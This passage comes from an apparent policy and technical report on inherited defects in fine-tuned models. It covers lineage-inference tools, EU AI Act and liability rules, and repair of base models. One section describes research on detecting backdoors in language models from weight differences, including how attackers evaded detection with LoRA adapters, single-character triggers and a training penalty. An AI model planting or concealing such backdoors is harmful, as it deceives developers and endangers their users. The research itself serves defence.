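Information also gets lost when one developer builds on another's model. Jewitt and colleagues checked whether applications kept the copyright notices of the models they used, as permissive licences require. Even when the model came with a complete notice, only 5.75% of applications preserved it. Copying a notice takes a minute and the licence requires it, so developers are probably no better at passing on warnings about defects, which no licence covers.

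A model's publisher and outsiders sometimes disagree about its origin. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported that a statistical pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE had a correlation of 0.927 with the same pattern in Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

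### Inferring lineage from weights

Fine-tuning usually moves a model's weights only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay close to those of its base. Two models that started from different random numbers have almost unrelated weights, even if they share a design. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool, also called modelDNA, that uses this difference in four steps:

1. It reads a sample of the model's weights, taking 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from each large table. The positions depend only on the table's role, layer and size, so the tool reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape. For a model with seven billion weights, it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes.
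2. It calculates the cosine similarity of the two samples, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated.
3. It makes three further comparisons. These cover how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer, the small lists of numbers that rescale signals between layers, and the strengths of the main directions in each table.
4. It combines the results into a probability that one model descends from the other. It reports a match at 0.9 or above and treats anything from 0.5 to 0.9 as inconclusive.

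For samples a and b, the cosine similarity is

Σ aᵢbᵢ / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| is the length of a. The two-weight model from earlier had weights (2, 3) before fine-tuning and (1, 3) afterwards, which gives 11 / √130, or 0.96. A heavily compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on public models whose makers had documented their origins. It ranked the right base first for all 13 models in the main test, and none of 107 wrong pairings reached the threshold. With so few cases, the true false alarm rate could be almost 3% and the miss rate about 20%. The wrong pairings came from different model families, so they don't show how well the tool separates closely related models. If a model matches two versions of Mistral 7B almost equally well, the tool reports a tie.

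The tool can't yet line up models with different numbers of layers, so it found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose maker had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The method in *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring the overall size of the weights in each layer and stretching the results to a common length. On more than 110 pairs of models, its scores distinguished between pairs of unrelated models, pairs of different-sized models from the same series, and pairs with a shared base.

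### Inferring lineage from outputs

Outsiders can't compare weights if a company keeps its model private. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, instead use the probabilities a model assigns to text they supply. Fine-tuning a model on a dataset raises the probability it assigns to the dataset's examples, and a model derived from the fine-tuned one tends to keep some of that increase.

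For a possible parent f and a model m, they calculate a deviation for each task τ:

δ_τ(f → m) = average of (S_m − S_f) over examples of the task

Here S is the average log probability per token that a model gives to the correct answer. If f is the true parent, only the task used to turn f into m should show a large rise. The score for f as the parent is therefore

s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

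where δ₁ and δ₂ are the two largest deviations and δ_min is the lowest.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base on maths, then fine-tunes the result on translation. Compared with the base, the final model's average log probability is 0.4 higher on maths, 0.6 higher on translation and unchanged on other tasks, so the base scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 as the parent. Compared with the maths model, the final model is 0.6 higher on translation and 0.1 lower on maths, so the maths model scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and is the better candidate. Testing the final model as the parent of the maths model instead gives 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, which shows that the maths model came first. The order matters because faults pass from parent to child, not from child to parent.

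An algorithm then finds the family tree with the highest total score. Ogawa and colleagues tested it on 25 trees of seven or nine models, built from Llama and Qwen bases with three or eight billion weights. It identified the right parent for 74% of models when the researchers used the actual fine-tuning examples, and for 56% when they used other examples of the same tasks. Random guessing would be right at most 17% of the time. For the trees built on Llama-3.1-8B, the algorithm was right for only 23% of models without the original examples, whereas assuming that every model came directly from the base was right for 33%.

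The method requires access to the probabilities a model assigns to supplied text, which many services don't offer. The investigator must also know all the tasks used in fine-tuning and have every intermediate model. A company that hired a contractor to fine-tune a model might meet these conditions, but a regulator looking at an unfamiliar product rarely would.

*TokenPrint* requires much less. Wu, Zhao and Chen give each model 250 short prompts and, for each prompt, list the 20 tokens it ranks as most likely to come next. They then divide the number of tokens two models' lists share by the number of distinct tokens across the two lists. If the lists share ten tokens, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. For five DeepSeek models with known bases, the true base was always among the two closest candidates but came first only once, so the method can narrow the search to a few related models but usually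 can't identify the exact base.

High overlap also doesn't prove that one model was derived from another. Models trained separately on identical data had an average overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their bases. An investigator who relied on this measure alone could accuse a developer of copying a model when the developer had only trained on the same web pages.

### How further changes hide a model's origin

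Each further round of fine-tuning makes an ancestor harder to recognise. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, using a method that needs the weights of the child and the suspected parent, as well as the parent's starting weights. They subtracted the child's weights from the parent's and added the difference to the starting weights to produce a third model. A trained network then checked whether the behaviour of the child and the third model together accounted for the parent's.

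In families of small image classifiers, scores for a direct parent clustered between 0.83 and 0.88. They fell to 0.54–0.57 for a grandparent and 0.39–0.45 for a great-grandparent, while unrelated models mostly scored below 0.2. On public language models, the method detected 97% of true relationships in a Llama-3.1-8B family, with 2% false alarms, and 99% in a Qwen2.5-1.5B family, with 1% false alarms.

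Merging creates a different problem, because the new model has several parents. Developers usually merge models by taking a weighted average of their weights. If x₀ is the shared base and the xᵢ are its fine-tuned versions, the merged weights y satisfy

y − x₀ ≈ Σ βᵢ (xᵢ − x₀)

and the task is to find the shares βᵢ. Suppose the base is (2, 3), one version is (1, 3) and another is (2, 1). An equal merge gives (1.5, 2). Subtracting the base leaves (−1, 0) and (0, −2) for the two versions and (−0.5, −1) for the merge, so each share must be 0.5.

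Bin Adil and Aamir solved this equation with modelDNA's samples. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models, they recovered shares within 0.011 of the published 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. But the tool did not confirm that Monarch-7B was a merge, because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise. The investigator also has to supply the right candidates. When the researchers left out a model's true parent, the calculation spread the shares over older ancestors. Ogawa and colleagues' method doesn't cover merges, since it assumes each model has one parent.

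Distillation trains a new model on another model's outputs, which leaves no link between their weights, so modelDNA can't detect it. Shang and colleagues try to get around this by training a copy of the suspected parent on the new model's outputs and testing that copy instead. In image classifiers, this detected 76% of cases when the distilled model's accuracy was 65.4%, compared with 89.9% for the original model. It detected only 36% when the distilled model's accuracy was 48.6%. Even the first result, which they describe as almost perfect, misses about a quarter of cases. This gap is important for developers concerned about inherited behaviour, because a distilled model can still learn its teacher's faults.

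Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also rearrange its internal components without changing its outputs, which defeats a direct comparison of weights. One of modelDNA's four signals can still work after this, but Bin Adil and Aamir do not claim that it stops a determined adversary. These methods are best for filling in missing records and checking doubtful ones. Failing to find a match is weak evidence that two models are unrelated.

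### Comparing a derivative's weights with its base

A developer who has both sets of weights can subtract the base's from the derivative's and examine what changed:

ΔW = W(derivative) − W(base)

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used the change in weights from fine-tuning to look for backdoors in Gemma 3 270M, a model with 270 million weights. The planted backdoor made the model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address when a trigger phrase appeared. A program identified the tokens most affected by the change in weights, compared these effects with those in clean fine-tuned models, and put the results on one page. A language model then read the page alongside a short description of the fine-tuning's intended purpose and decided whether anything else looked suspicious.

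The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and seven of 320 clean ones, a false alarm rate of 2.2%. If only one derivative in 100 had this backdoor, about 28% of the method's alarms would be correct, because among 10,000 derivatives it would flag about 85 of the 100 backdoored models and 217 of the 9,900 clean ones.

The detector flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, although LoRA is a common way to fine-tune. It also missed all 12 models with a backdoor that changed a single character of the address, which a careful attacker might well prefer. On a model with one billion weights, it found all nine backdoors and flagged none of 27 clean models, but Bulut describes this as only a first check.

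Running the models worked better. Bulut gave the base and the derivative the same six programming tasks and listed the tokens that the derivative had become more likely to write. Given this list, the language model flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The difference could be chance for full fine-tuning but is far too large to be chance for adapters. A planted behaviour may therefore leave signs in a model's probabilities even when its visible answers look normal.

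Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to recover the trigger itself. For every token in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly fine-tuning's change to the early layers acts on that token, compared with the changes in a few clean fine-tuned models. The top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, which both have fewer than 500 million weights. A developer could then try phrases containing that token.

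An attacker who knew about the method could defeat it. When Khilar added a training penalty for leaving this trace, the method failed on every model tested, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not change. Detection may also get worse as models get larger. Khilar cites an earlier method for detecting poisoned adapters whose AUC (0.5 is no better than guessing) fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with seven billion.

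Both methods assume that the base is clean. In the earlier backdoor example, the base had weights (2, 3, −10), where the third weight responded to the trigger, and clean fine-tuning produced (1, 0, −10). The difference, (−1, −3, 0), doesn't reveal the backdoor because fine-tuning left the third weight unchanged. A developer can compare the base with its predecessor if the maker has published one, but the first pretrained model has no earlier trusted version to compare with. Weight differences can therefore help a developer check a contractor's work, but they can't show that the model the contractor started from was clean.

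### A minimum test plan for inherited faults

A developer can test for known kinds of fault without knowing how pretraining produced them. A minimum plan has five steps:

1. **Fix the versions.** Record the hashes of the base and the derivative, along with the fine-tuning data, the training settings and any instructions that the product always gives the model.
2. **List the faults that would matter.** Start with the defects reported for the base, then add those that could harm the product's users. A recruitment tool needs tests for social bias, while a coding agent needs tests for unsafe commands.
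3. **Run the same tests on the base and the derivative.** Use the same inputs, settings and method of grading. If the base can't follow the question format, compare the probabilities it gives to each possible answer. Have people read a sample, since automatic graders can react to a change in style.
4. **Include conditions that the fine-tuning data lacks.** If the data is all in English, test every other language the product supports. If it contains only polite requests, test hostile ones, and if it contains only clear photographs, test dark or altered ones. Faults are most likely to survive where the new data gave the model no reason to change.
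5. **Fine-tune another base on the same data and repeat the tests.** Run each version with several random seeds if possible.

The fifth step takes the most resources, but it distinguishes between explanations that the other steps can't. The table shows four invented results for the share of test cases in which a fault appears.

| Original base | Its derivative | Derivative of another base | Most likely source |
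|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 6% | The original base |
| 5% | 28% | 27% | The fine-tuning data |
| 5% | 28% | 6% | A hidden tendency of the original base that fine-tuning brought out |
| 30% | 28% | 27% | The fine-tuning data, or a fault that both bases share |

Without the last column, the second and third rows would look identical. A developer who can't afford to fine-tune a second model can at least test another base as published, but this test would also miss a tendency that appears only after fine-tuning.

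The number of test cases limits what the plan can detect. A developer needs about 435 separate cases for each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a fault rate of 10% from one of 5%. Fewer are usually enough if both models answer the same questions. If a fault never appears in 300 cases, its true rate could still be about 1%. Such a result also gives no assurance that the model is free of a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

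The developer should keep the results from both models and give them to anyone who adapts the derivative further. That person can then tell an old fault from a new one without repeating all the work.

### What the EU AI Act requires base developers to disclose

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document their models. The provider is usually the organisation that developed the model. Providers must also give certain information to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems. A company that fine-tunes a model heavily enough may take on some of these duties.

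The information must give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII of the Act sets the minimum content, which includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence, as well as what a company needs to integrate the model. Where applicable, the model's provider must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how it selected the data.

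The minimum list does not include test results for biases, weaknesses or backdoors. A serious known defect could count as a limitation that the provider must explain, but the Act does not specify which defects to test for. Authorities can ask for more information than downstream providers can, including how the model's provider looked for biases in the training data. For models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the documentation for authorities must also cover evaluation results and any adversarial testing.

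The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, which marks whether each item is for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. In one field, the provider lists the names and versions of any general-purpose models it modified or fine-tuned to make the new one. Providers who sign the chapter commit to keeping the documentation up to date and to answering downstream providers' requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days.

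The Act exempts many open models from these documentation duties. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only non-commercial use or restrict companies above a certain number of users. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content.

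This leaves a gap for the derivatives discussed here, since developers most often adapt open models. A company that builds on an exempt base can inspect and test its weights, but has no right under Article 53 to the provider's documentation. Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 also have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to Meta's Llama 3.1, whether or not the model is exempt.

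The duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

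*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026), reports that downstream providers also have their own channel for complaints about a base developer's documentation, copyright policy or security. A company can use it if a developer ignores its requests. The same article reports that the EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Neither delay affects the duties of general-purpose model providers.

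### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, which a company can use to check quickly whether its software contains a component with a known flaw. An AI bill of materials does the same for a model and can list its base, datasets, licence, limitations and test results. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for AI. If every product had such a record, a regulator could search for all products that use a particular base instead of inferring each product's lineage separately.

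An automatic tool can create these records from existing model pages, but it can't supply facts that the publisher left out. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used one to generate records for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. About 73% of the records gave a licence and 39% named a dataset, but only 9.8% included an assessment of safety risks.

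Even the score of 54 overstates how useful the records are for finding faults, because 20 of the 100 points come from basic fields such as the format version and serial number, which the tool filled in for every model. The part of the score based on the model card, which covers topics such as datasets and limitations, averaged only 19.5% of its available points. Some gaps may come from the tool rather than the publishers, since a few fields were empty in all or nearly all of the records.

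A complete record could still be false if it only repeats what a publisher claims. Erfan and colleagues describe a system called AIBoMGen that creates the record during training instead. It records the datasets, model details and computing environment, adds hashes of the files and signs the result. A later developer can use the hashes and signature to check that nobody has altered the record or swapped the files. If each developer in a chain did this and attached the results of the test plan, the next one would know which model they had received and which faults others had tested it for.

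## Who is responsible for an inherited defect

Suppose a developer publishes a base language model, and a small company fine-tunes it on 20,000 doctors' notes to make a tool that suggests which patients need an urgent heart test. A clinic buys the tool. Eight months later, a researcher finds that the base model rates the same symptoms as less urgent when the notes describe a woman. Most of the company's notes described men, so fine-tuning did little to correct this. By then the tool has advised against testing a woman who later had a heart attack.

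| Party | Could it have prevented the injury? | Can it repair the fault? | Whom should it tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Perhaps, by testing for bias between the sexes, though it didn't know about the heart tool | In the base, but not in copies that others hold | Every developer it knows to be using the base |
| Company | Yes, by comparing pairs of notes that differ only in the patient's sex | In its own tool | The clinic, the authorities and the base developer |
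| Clinic | Hardly, since it sees too few cases to notice a pattern | No, but it can stop using the tool or have doctors review its advice | The company and the affected patients |
| Patient | No | No | The clinic or an authority, if she suspects the tool |

The company had the best chance to prevent this injury, because it knew the tool's purpose and could have run the paired test cheaply. But other companies' products may have the same fault, and only the base developer can correct the version that future products will start from. So the company may owe the patient compensation even though the base developer is better placed to protect everyone else.

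### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes its generality, its capabilities or its systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risk that the most advanced models pose. As an indication, this happens when

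compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token. For the seven-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model, which learned from 6.08 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (6.08 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.6 × 10²³ operations

A third of that is 8.5 × 10²². Supervised fine-tuning on 45.4 billion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10²¹, or 0.75% of the original compute, so it falls far short. Because the number of weights is the same in both calculations, the test depends only on whether the modifier trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For this base model, that threshold would be about two trillion tokens.

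A modifier may not know the original compute and may have no way to estimate it. The guidelines then provide fixed values:

| Original model | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | ⅓ × 10²⁵ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Any other general-purpose model | ⅓ × 10²³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²² operations |

The fixed values are usually stricter than the relative test, because most models in each group were trained with more compute than the group's usual minimum. If a base model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a third of that would be 3 × 10²⁴, about 90 times the fixed value. A developer that keeps its base model's training compute secret can therefore make its customers more likely to take on a provider's duties.

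The Commission's draft set a fixed threshold for everyone, about 3 × 10²¹ operations according to the law-firm site mhc.ie. Fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on 45.4 billion tokens takes about 8.7 × 10²¹ operations, so the draft would have made the developer a provider. The Commission defends the relative threshold by arguing that training a larger model on the same data takes more compute.

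According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases. Composer 2 appears to be one. Cursor used about three times as much compute for it as Kimi K2.5's developer had used, or nine times the threshold. For Composer 2.5, it used about 17 times the threshold. Cursor would still count as a provider only if it supplies the model in the EU and the model is general enough. It is debatable whether a coding model is.

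### What the compute test misses

A modification far below the threshold can weaken safeguards. In Nikkumbh and colleagues' experiment, 1,800 harmless instructions weakened a model's refusals in Korean. Even if each instruction and its answer totalled 1,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly a millionth of the lower fixed value. Someone could also plant a backdoor by fine-tuning and stay well below the threshold.

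A modification far above the threshold, such as Cursor's training on code, can still leave an unrelated defect in place. A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only the modification, including its new training data, and not the model behaviour it left unchanged, which is where an inherited defect would be.

This limit doesn't apply to the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Someone who modifies such a model heavily enough to become its provider must assess and reduce the systemic risks of the resulting model, including those that came from the base. The Commission justifies this by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how so large a modification will change the risk. The same argument supports making the base developer responsible for small modifications that weaken refusals, since researchers have repeatedly shown that these occur.

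The test also seems to apply to each modification separately. If three companies modify a model in turn, each using 20% of the original compute, together they use 60%, but none of them passes the threshold.

The compute test is only an indication of whether a model has changed significantly, so the Commission could still treat a small modification that strips a powerful model's safeguards as a significant change in systemic risk. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Although the test is a poor way to decide who should look for defects, it is a reasonable way to decide who writes documentation, and most small companies can tell in a few minutes that they fall below it.

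### Modified high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or as medical devices, and under these rules the amount of compute used for fine-tuning doesn't affect who counts as the provider. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The company in the heart example is therefore the provider of the tool whether it fine-tuned the base model on 20,000 notes or two trillion tokens.

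The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, strengthened Article 25. If a new provider takes over a system, the original provider must now tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it documentation and the access it needs for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. It could therefore withhold information about known defects from the next developer by adding one sentence to its terms of use.

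If a company builds a high-risk system on a bare model instead of a finished system, it and the model's supplier must agree in writing on what information, access and assistance the company needs. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. The amendment named models explicitly and added fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover for breaches. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, reported in March that European Parliament officials wanted to extend these duties to providers of general-purpose models and to add penalties.

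A developer whose base model has tens of thousands of derivatives probably could not negotiate a written agreement with every provider that builds a high-risk system on one. A standard agreement published with the weights might work, but the Commission has not yet settled whether it would. The Omnibus requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25.

None of this helps the patient yet, because the European Union has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 25. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, but these rules won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

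Supervision is also divided. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models and most systems developed by the same company group as their underlying model. National authorities are normally responsible for systems built by independent companies. The heart tool and its base model would therefore have different regulators, who would need to share their findings.

One amendment makes prevention easier by letting providers and deployers of any AI system or model now process sensitive personal data, such as health records or ethnic origin, to detect and correct harmful bias if no other data would do. Strict safeguards apply, and nobody has to carry out such checks outside the high-risk rules.

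### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive offers the patient a more direct remedy. It expressly covers software and AI systems. EU countries must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. A claimant only has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, not that anyone was careless.

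The company that sells the heart tool is its manufacturer and is liable for defects in its components, including the base model. It can't defend itself by showing that the fault came from pretraining. It is liable even if it used too little compute to become a provider of the model under the Commission's guidelines, because those guidelines apply only to the AI Act.

The patient may also be able to claim against the base developer as the manufacturer of a defective component. If the company and the base developer are both liable, she can recover the full amount from either, and they can then divide the cost. The base developer could argue that the base model was safe enough for general use and that the defect lay in the company's decision to use it for heart patients without testing it.

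Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a base model would probably qualify for this exclusion, but a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services might not. When the exclusion applies, the company that builds the base model into a commercial product remains liable for the defect.

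Another defence lets people who substantially modify someone else's finished product avoid liability by showing that the defect lies in a part their modification didn't affect. In the two-weight model, the modifier could point to the second weight, which fine-tuning on (1, 0) left unchanged. In a deep network, fine-tuning usually changes many weights that also contribute to the defect, so nobody can separate a "part" as neatly. Even with LoRA, the output depends on the original and added weights together. Courts will have to decide how to apply the defence.

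In countries that allow this defence, manufacturers can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The defence would be weak for the heart tool, because paired tests for bias are well known. It would be stronger for a backdoor with an unknown trigger, because no current test can rule one out.

A patient without access to the model may struggle to prove that it was defective. Courts can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if one is at least likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A company that ran the same tests on the base model and its derivative would have useful evidence, though the results could also count against it.

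The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. Discrimination and purely financial loss don't qualify on their own. If the company had built a recruitment tool with the same bias, a rejected applicant would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

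### Incident reports and American compute thresholds

Compensation comes after someone has been harmed. Other users of the same base model could learn of a defect sooner from incident reports, but the laws that require these reports differ in which events and companies they cover.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Reporting begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights, among others | Normally 15 days at most, or 10 after a death | With the high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028 |
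| AI Act, models with systemic risk | The model's provider | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | January 2027 |

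California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by dividing training into stages. Under SB 53, however, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it used that much compute itself. Someone who weakens a frontier model's safeguards with a small fine-tuning run therefore has no reporting duty under that law. New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53.

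SB 53 defines a critical safety incident roughly as a catastrophe, a loss of control that causes death or injury, or the theft of weights with similar results, so the patient's heart attack wouldn't count. The law also lets members of the public submit reports, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers. These laws are useful for the worst outcomes, but they would reveal few of the ordinary inherited defects.

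Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, the clinic would tell the company about the heart attack and the company would tell a national authority. The Act does not expressly require the company to tell the base developer, or the base developer to warn other companies that use the same base. Medical-device law already requires the company to report serious incidents to the authorities, but those reports don't automatically reach users of the base in other industries.

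### Repairing a base and its derivatives

Software developers have an established way to handle faults in shared components. Someone who finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the component's maintainer, who prepares a fix and then publishes a notice with a standard identifier. Companies check their lists of components for the affected version and install the fixed one. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make part of this compulsory. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product must report it to the maintainer and share any fix it has made. Since 11 September 2026, the Act has also required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a vulnerability in their product.

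The Cyber Resilience Act would probably cover a backdoor in a base model, because an attacker can exploit it. The Act wouldn't cover a prejudice or a gap in knowledge, and it exempts medical devices. A channel for reporting defects in base models would have to accept reports of all these cases and assign each defect an identifier, so that developers could tell whether two reports described the same one. A useful report would include the exact model version, inputs that reproduce the fault, and the fault's rate in both the base model and the derivative.

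The base developer then has to reach the people who use the base. It can write to its customers and registered users, but anyone can download public weights without leaving a name. Fewer than a third of the models on Hugging Face list a base, so even a notice to the publisher of every listed derivative would miss many. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think-tank, calls platforms that host large numbers of models influential intermediaries that the AI Act hardly covers. These platforms could be pivotal in monitoring risks and sharing information. When a developer uploads a model to a hub, the Commission treats the developer, not the hub, as the provider. Requiring hubs to forward defect notices to the publishers of listed derivatives would cost little and reach more people than a notice on the base's own page.

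A notice about a backdoor needs more care, because attackers could use a published trigger against every derivative whose developer hadn't acted. The base developer could first tell the developers of known derivatives, who could block inputs containing the trigger while they retrained. Some derivatives the base developer didn't know about would stay exposed however long it delayed the public notice.

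The correction is also harder to pass on. A software company can often replace one faulty component and keep the rest of its program, whereas each derivative has its own altered copy of the base's weights. Suppose the maker of the two-weight base corrects it from (2, 3) to (2, 0). A derivative with weights (1, 3) keeps the fault. Its developer could add the difference between the two bases, (0, −3), and get (1, 0), which is correct. But suppose another developer's data had already removed the fault, leaving (1, 0). Adding the same difference gives (1, −3), which relies on the background as much as the faulty version did, but in the opposite direction.

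In a large network, nobody can predict from the weights alone whether such a transfer will work. The reliable course is to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected base and then repeat the tests, including tests for things that used to work. With LoRA, a developer can save time by attaching an existing adapter to the corrected base, but the adapter was trained to fit the old weights, so the combination still needs testing.

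A correction can also disrupt products that were working properly. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses AI systems from different vendors. One vendor improves a system that scores patients' risk before surgery. Two other systems use this score, one to advise on anaesthetics and one to set alarm levels after surgery. Because the scores now mean something different, these two systems may perform worse even though nobody has changed them.

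The law may also discourage repairs, because a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment of whether the system complies with the Act. A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't plan for it and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Schnurr considers a vendor who replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment system with a newer version, and concludes that whether this change is substantial depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated. A provider could therefore plan for a corrected base model from the start and specify the tests that any replacement must pass. Under EU guidance on product rules, the provider also need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification didn't affect.

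Withdrawal is the last resort. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it conducts certain proceedings under the Act. If a company offers a model only through its own servers, it can switch off the faulty version for everyone, including customers who fine-tuned it there. If it has published the weights, it can only remove its own copy and ask others to do the same. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights.

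Even removing the official copy has a drawback, because developers of derivatives need the original to work out which faults they inherited. The original developer would do better to mark the faulty version clearly, stop offering it for new products and keep it available for testing. If the fault is a dangerous backdoor, the developer could limit access to people who can show they need it.

Software's record suggests that correcting a base model would not quickly remove a defect from the deployed models that inherited it. In December 2021 the maintainers of Log4j, a widely used logging program, released a correction for a severe vulnerability within about two weeks of the first report. A US government review board still expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer, even though that correction was far easier to install than a corrected base model would be.

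### Where the duties should fall

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, a legal article, distinguishes model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and uses four principles to allocate duties among them: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. In the heart example, these principles point to different parties. The base developer controlled the pretraining data and was probably most capable of finding the fault. The company could best foresee the injury and earned money from the tool.

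The argument for placing the main duties on base developers is that one test of or correction to a base model can help thousands of products. A base developer also knows things no customer can find out, such as which data it removed before pretraining. If it bore none of the cost of inherited defects, it would have little financial reason to look for them.

Makers of open models object that they can't foresee every use and often earn nothing from the products that others build. Strict duties might lead them to stop publishing weights. That would hurt researchers and small businesses, who can run open models on their own computers and adapt them cheaply. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power (quoted in MIT Technology Review, summarised in *Media Monitor*, 2026). Anthropic took the opposing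 view in September 2026, according to the same report, arguing that the open Chinese model GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute, but it is right that a developer can't cut off access to weights that people have already downloaded.

One reason to place the duties on downstream developers is that they know their users and can test the finished product. Local courts can also reach them when the base developer is out of reach. But a company with five employees can't audit a trillion-weight model, and thousands of companies would be searching the same base model for the same faults.

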